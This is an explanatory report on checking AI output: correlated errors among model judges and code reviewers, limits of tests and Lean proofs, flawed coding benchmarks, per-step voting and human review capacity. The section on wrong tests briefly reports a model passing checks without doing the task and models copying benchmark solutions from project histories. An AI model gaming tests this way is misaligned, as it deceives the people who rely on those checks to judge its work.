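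Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted any wrong answer that it had also chosen, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models as judges by having them pick the better of two responses and checking their choices against trusted labels. Five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, served as ten judges. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

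The correlation was higher among three of the strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. Among six strong models, errors by judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

Song's data seem more favourable to outside reviewers. Two sessions of the same model shared 52% to 62% of the planted errors they found, while the fresh Opus 4.6 reviews shared 37% to 46% with the outside models. But those same-model sessions had identical weights, unlike the three Gemini judges, which were different models. Song also notes that the overlap can be lower when reviewers find different numbers of errors.

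A judge with a different design can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They collected verdicts from three language models on the rating tasks where Jev made its 84 most confident errors. Of the 252 verdicts, 96% matched Jev's answer, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 that had several ratings.

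Shared training is one possible cause. The training code for the Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples. Rao and Callison-Burch could not test this explanation for Jev because its training data are not public.

### Why a vote can lose to its best member

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

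Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. The average model scored only 0.746, so someone who did not know which model was best would have gained about ten percentage points by taking a vote. If the models' errors had been independent, though, a majority of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time. The vote also gave the two weakest models, which scored below 0.6, the same weight as the best, so correlated errors and unequal ability both contributed to the result.

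The effect of correlation is clearer in the three strong judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, because those judges were nearly equal in accuracy. Their average accuracy was 92%, and their majority vote was correct 93.3% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with the same accuracy would have been correct about 98% of the time.

Adding weaker models to a panel can make it more independent without making it more accurate than its best members. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six strong ones, which doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the best three judges.

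A team can also put a low-cost judge first and send only its uncertain cases to a language model. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with Jev first, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single low-cost judge. The main benefit was lower cost, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev. The second judge never saw Jev's confident errors, but it would have repeated most of them.

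### A thousand outputs and two reviewers

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Each of two reviewers catches 60% of the wrong ones and falsely flags 10% of the 900 good ones. If the reviewers are independent and a flag from either is enough, the errors left are

100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16.

Now suppose that 20 of the errors are invisible to both reviewers. To catch 60 errors overall, each reviewer has to catch 60 of the other 80, or 75%. The errors left are then

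20 + 80 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 25.

Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but because they share a blind spot, the pair leaves 25 errors instead of 16. A third independent reviewer would reduce the 16 to about 6, while a third with the same blind spot would reduce the 25 only to about 21.

The number of good outputs flagged is 900 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 171, if the reviewers' false alarms are independent. Requiring both reviewers to flag an output removes most of these but leaves more errors than a single reviewer does:

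| | One reviewer | Either flag counts | Both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left, independent reviewers | 40 | 16 | 64 |
| Errors left, 20 invisible to both | 40 | 25 | 55 |
| Good outputs flagged | 90 | 171 | 9 |

A team deciding whether to add the second reviewer should look at the extra flags it would raise. If the reviewers are independent, the second catches 24 more errors and raises 81 more false alarms, so 23% of its additional flags are correct. If they share the blind spot, it catches 15 more errors and raises the same 81 false alarms, so 16% are correct. By comparison, 40% of the first reviewer's flags are correct.

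The assumed blind spot gives a correlation of 0.375 between the reviewers' misses. Song's counts for the fresh Opus 4.6 review and GPT-5.4 give about 0.31, so a shared blind spot of this size is realistic. If the misses in that study had been independent, two reviewers with the same individual results would together have matched about 96 errors instead of 85.

### Reports from developers of code-review tools

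Developers of AI code review tools have published figures from their own use. Most measure how programmers responded to the reviewer's comments, so they provide little information about errors the reviewer missed.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI runs on every pull request, or proposed change to a program. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, the company's coding agent, with additional training for review. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people.

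The figure for Codex's own code may be lower because the reviewer raises more false alarms there, or because programmers respond differently to comments on code they did not write. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found fewer in Codex's code than in human code, and the gap widened when it had less computation. The test included only bugs that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, so it could not reveal bugs that both models miss. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code so far, but acknowledge that the two samples differ.

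In one study, a reviewer that could read the whole code repository and run the code caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the change. A team can therefore improve a review by giving the same model more information.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a tool that sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel and then verifies their findings. Within Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The actual share of false alarms may be higher, because engineers can ignore a wrong finding without marking it. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25.

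Voting can also filter the findings of repeated reviews. An early version of Bugbot, the software company Cursor's code reviewer, reviewed each change eight times, with the parts of the change in a different order each time. It then used a majority vote to discard reported bugs that too few passes had found. This reduces random false alarms but also removes real bugs that are hard to find.

When Bugbot launched in July 2025, programmers fixed 52% of the bugs it reported before merging the change. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao reports a rate of 78% in a later sample of about 50,000 pull requests, compared with 45% for Codex and 47% for GitHub Copilot. Cursor, which makes Bugbot, ran this comparison itself and used a language model to decide whether each comment had led to a fix. OpenAI reports a higher overall rate for its own reviewer, 52.7%. Zhao treats the unresolved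 reports as false alarms, although some may have been real bugs that nobody fixed.

GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* explains that the main agent in the Copilot command-line tool can send its plan, code or tests to a different model, which reports problems but does not edit files. Sessions that run on a GPT model get a Claude reviewer, and Claude sessions get a GPT reviewer (GitHub, 2026).

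In GitHub's own evaluation, adding this reviewer to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and Opus, a more capable Claude model. Determining whether the gain came from using a different model family would also require knowing how much Sonnet improves when the reviewer is a second Sonnet session or a Claude model as capable as Opus.

### What to measure before paying for a second reviewer

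A team should start with a sample of its own outputs whose errors it already knows, and run both reviewers on the whole sample. The most useful number is how many errors the second reviewer finds that the first missed. The team should compare this with how many more errors it would find by spending the same money in other ways, such as on a second run of the first reviewer, two runs of the stronger reviewer, or additional executable tests. Song matched the number of reviews but could not match their cost.

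The number of errors that both reviewers miss has to come from the trusted labels, because the reviewers' results alone give too low an estimate. With independent reviewers, one could estimate the total number of errors by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap. For Song's pair, that gives

56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102,

although there were 150. In the example with the shared blind spot, each reviewer finds 60 errors and they have 45 in common, which gives 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. The 20 invisible errors do not appear in the estimate at all.

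The sample has to contain enough errors. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose a voting method, but their open-weight judges were wrong more than a third of the time. If only 10% of a team's outputs are wrong, 100 outputs contain about ten errors. Even with 100 errors, if a pair of reviewers misses 16, the margin of error is about seven either way, so the team could barely distinguish 16 misses from 25. Planting errors is faster than labelling 1,000 outputs to find about 100 errors, but planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Bugs that users report after both reviewers have passed a change are a useful supplement because they are real errors that both reviewers missed.

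The team also needs to know what share of the second reviewer's additional flags are correct and how long each takes to check. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected saving from a correct finding against the time spent checking it and the expected harm from a false alarm. Suppose checking a flag takes ten minutes and a false alarm does no other harm. If 23% of the additional flags are correct, catching an error must save at least 10 / 0.23, or about 44 minutes, to justify the checking. If 16% are correct, it must save just over an hour.

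OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a way to keep measuring a review bot after deployment. A language model lists every suggestion that the bot or people made on a pull request and checks which ones the final code includes. Precision is the share of the bot's suggestions that programmers adopted, and recall is the bot's share of all adopted suggestions. This takes little human work, but both figures leave out errors that neither the bot nor a person noticed. The team should repeat the full measurement with known errors whenever it changes the model that writes the code or the one that reviews it, since a newer reviewer may find more errors even though a larger share of those it misses are ones the writing model also misses.

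## Checking AI output with tests, proofs and votes at each step

Two models can make the same mistake because they were trained on much of the same text. Tests, type checkers, calculators and proof checkers are ordinary programs, so they do not pick up mistakes from training text. When they miss a wrong result, it is usually because somebody set them up to check too little or the wrong thing.

### What a pass guarantees

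| Check | What a pass guarantees | A wrong result that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | A program that fails on an input nobody tried |
| Type checking | Each operation receives the kind of data it expects | An area calculated as width plus height |
| Recomputing with a tool | The arithmetic is right | A correct sum of the wrong numbers |
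| Proof checking | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A correct proof of a different statement |

In the 2026 repeat of the N-version experiment, 16 programs that had passed 200 random tests apparently went on to fail on the same 419 of a million inputs. A program that fails on a share p of inputs passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so each of the 16 had a

(1 − 0.000419)^200 ≈ 0.92

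chance of passing. After 200 random tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the program fails on less than about 1.5% of inputs. Even that holds only if the test inputs resemble the ones the program will meet in use.

A type checker examines the code without running it, so its result applies to every input. It catches only mistakes in the kind of data used, such as adding a name to a price. Programmers can make it catch more by defining narrower types. If metres and feet are separate types, for example, the checker reports an error when code adds one to the other.

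Recomputing with a tool removes arithmetic errors but not mistakes in setting up the calculation. Suppose a shop takes 20% off a price of $100 and then another 10% off the reduced price. A model that wrongly adds the two percentages will use a calculator to compute 100 × 0.7 and get $70. The multiplication is correct, but the customer should pay 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = $72.

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. The proof acts as a certificate, as in a certifying algorithm, and the program that checks it is far simpler than the model that found it. A proof that passes the check holds for every case the statement covers. But the statement may differ from what its author meant to prove. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers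 also never goes below 0, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning.

Likewise, a sorting program that always returns an empty list would satisfy a formal requirement that covered only the order of the output.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also released Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, a repository figure cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700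 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. One sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection. The true share with errors is probably higher, because this counts only errors found in about the first day.

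A complete Lean proof of the same claim could not have contained this sign error, because a later step would not have followed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half of the results that have no Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The article also reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

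Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that a Lean proof does not show that a result is new or important. For the results that do have Lean proofs, readers also have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the manuscript.

The risk of formalizing the wrong statement is greatest when one model writes both the manuscript and its Lean version. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems by an internal version of its model Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts and then to write the Lean versions. If the model had misread a problem, it could easily have repeated the misreading in Lean, and the proof would still have passed.

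Quartz (2026) reports that the August release contained no uses of "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof in Lean. A proof without "sorry" can still depend on an extra assumption that its author declared as an axiom, and Lean can list these on request. A mathematician who reads that list, the formal statement and the definitions it uses can then rely on the computer to check the proof. This saves a lot of reading, because the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

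### When the tests are wrong

Good tests are hard to write, as the history of two well-known benchmarks shows. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

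OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

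One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation". The problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The tests covered all three, but the problem description mentioned only one.

These flaws cause false alarms and are concentrated in the problems that models fail. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems (27.6%), so it shows that at least 16% of the full set has serious flaws, but it gives no estimate for the rest.

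OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

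Some of these tests cover too little of the requested feature and let wrong solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. These tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones, because nobody has a reason to investigate a pass.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro also suggest that wrong or lucky solutions pass. The best models reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks must be broken ones that these models passed. Some of those solutions may still be correct, since a model can guess an unstated requirement. Others may come from models that found the answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

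A system trained or selected to pass a check may learn to pass it without doing the task. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, saw one OpenAI model do this often enough that its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted such passes, and it considered none of the estimates robust. A team that uses tests to train or select a system therefore needs separate tests that the system has never been optimised against to find out whether it does the task.

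Imperfect tests are also less reliable on difficult tasks. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, and a model keeps trying until a program passes. If 70% of its attempts are correct, the share of wrong programs among those that pass is

0.3 × 0.05 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 2%.

If only 10% of the model's attempts are correct, the share of passing programs that are wrong is 0.045 / 0.145, or about 31%. Tests that work well for routine changes could therefore let through many more wrong programs when the model attempts something near the limit of its ability.

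### Checking each step or only the result

AI agents often work through a long series of steps, each using the result of the one before. If a task has 100 steps and the model independently has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance that the whole task is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Suppose instead that three copies of the model do each step and the majority answer goes on to the next step. If their errors are independent and any two wrong answers match, the probability of a wrong vote is 0.0003 by the TMR formula, so the chance of completing all 100 steps correctly rises to 0.9997^100, or 97%.

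Copies of a model do not make independent errors, however. Suppose that 30% of errors are shared by all three copies. Each step then has a 0.3% chance of a shared error, which always wins the vote, and each copy also has a 0.7% chance of an error of its own. The vote is wrong with probability

0.003 + 3 × 0.007² ≈ 0.00315,

and the chance of completing the task correctly falls to 73%. More copies would hardly help, because the shared errors alone limit it to 0.997^100, or 74%.

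| Arrangement | Chance that the task is right | Steps of work |
|---|---|---|
| One run without checks | 37% | 100 |
| Three complete runs and a vote on the final result | 30% | 300 |
| A three-way vote at each step, with independent errors | 97% | 300 |
| A three-way vote at each step, with 30% of errors shared | 73% | 300 |

Voting only on the final result is worse than not voting, because a complete run is more likely to be wrong than right, and TMR makes such a unit even less reliable. In practice, wrong results would often differ, so the vote might at least reveal an error. Voting at each step can take less work than the table shows. If the system generates a third answer only when the first two disagree, it needs about 202 steps of work instead of 300.

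If the task has an exact check, the system can repeat whatever fails. Suppose the task has 100 steps, each with a 1% error rate. Suppose also that a check takes as long as one step and catches every error, and that each repeat is a fresh attempt with the same error rate. With a single check at the end, the system needs 2.7 attempts on average, which take as long as about 276 steps, including the checks. Checking after every step reduces this to about 202 steps, and checking after every ten steps reduces it to about 122.

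The best interval between checks is about √(v/q) steps, where q is the error rate per step and v is the time a check takes, measured in steps. The formula for checkpoints has the same kind of square root. If a check takes a hundredth of a step, as a quick test might, the best interval is one step and the total is about 102.

The system still needs a check on the final result, for the reason given in the end-to-end argument. Two parts of a program can each pass their own tests even if one returns a length in metres and the other expects feet. A final check also catches errors that every copy makes, which votes accept. With 30% of errors shared, about 26% of the 100-step tasks contain at least one such error. An exact final check would reject those results, but repeating the work with the same model would not correct them.

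### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting at each step on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

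Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, proposed one move. The model received a strategy for the puzzle, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

If each answer is correct with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

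1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With an error rate of 1% and a lead of three, about one decision in a million is wrong, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of four reduces this to about one wrong decision in 96 million and raises the chance to 99%. Because each extra vote of lead cuts errors about a hundredfold, the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and total calls grow as s × ln s. The model's actual error rate was nearer one in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough.

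The system solved the puzzle without an error. It needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total, and the extra calls for disputed moves added negligibly to the cost. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by its estimated cost for the whole task. Every other proprietary model they compared would have cost thousands of dollars more, including some that made fewer errors.

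The method requires that, at every step, the correct answer be more likely than any wrong one and the copies' errors be nearly independent. In a preliminary test, two runs of the same 10,000 moves had no wrong moves in common. In the full run, however, the first two answers were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

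Meyerson and colleagues reduced these coincidences by discarding answers that were too long or had the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, perhaps because the model's reasoning had become confused. A parser that repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them let more shared errors through.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because a short conventional program can solve it, the strategy was in the prompt, and the system could compare two answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan, and they leave planning to future work. Writing a report or designing a program does not come with a list of tiny steps, and two good answers will seldom match word for word. To use the method on those tasks, someone would first have to find a way to divide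 the work and to decide whether two answers agree.

### How much people can review

When no program can check a result, a person often has to check it, and models now produce work faster than people can read it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages.

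*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

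| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after the change. Given the rise in volume, the shares in the table imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

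Two common signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not show that the code was as good as before. When reviewers approve more changes without comment, a steady merge rate may only mean that they have lowered their standards. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a bug may go unnoticed for months or get a small fix instead. Neither measure covers service outages or how hard the code will be to maintain, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out harm to quality.

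The amount of human review varies widely between settings. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for those with such signs was typically 8 percentage points lower. This difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may come mainly from a few people who submit many pull requests. However, reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds.

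People cannot read everything, so their time is best spent on questions that no program can answer, such as whether the tests or the formal statement express what the user wanted, and whether to take an irreversible action.

### A procedure for choosing the checks

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to read 100 suppliers' invoices and pay them. A designer could choose the checks in this order:

1. Write down what a correct result must satisfy before the agent starts, and have somebody who knows the purpose read it. Here, each payment must match an invoice and an order, go to the account on record for that supplier, and happen only once.
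2. Use an exact check wherever one exists and takes little time. A program can add up the items on each invoice, compare the total with the payment and search for duplicates. No model needs to vote on a sum.
3. Check between steps where a later step depends on an earlier one. If the agent misreads a currency, every later calculation will be consistent and wrong, so the check belongs immediately after the reading. Where no exact check exists but answers are short enough to compare, two separate readings with a third to settle disagreements will catch many errors. A different model or a text-recognition program should do one of the readings, because copies of one model may misread the same invoice in the same way.
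4. Check the complete result against the original documents. The sum of all payments should match the sum of the invoices, which the checking program should work out from the documents instead of from the agent's notes.
5. Get an independent review before any action that is hard to undo. The agent can prepare all 100 payments without risk, since anyone can delete a draft. Before the bank sends the money, a person should look at the payments that are unusually large, go to a new account or caused a disagreement earlier, as well as a random sample of the others. The random sample matters because it is the only part of the review that can reveal errors which every earlier check missed.
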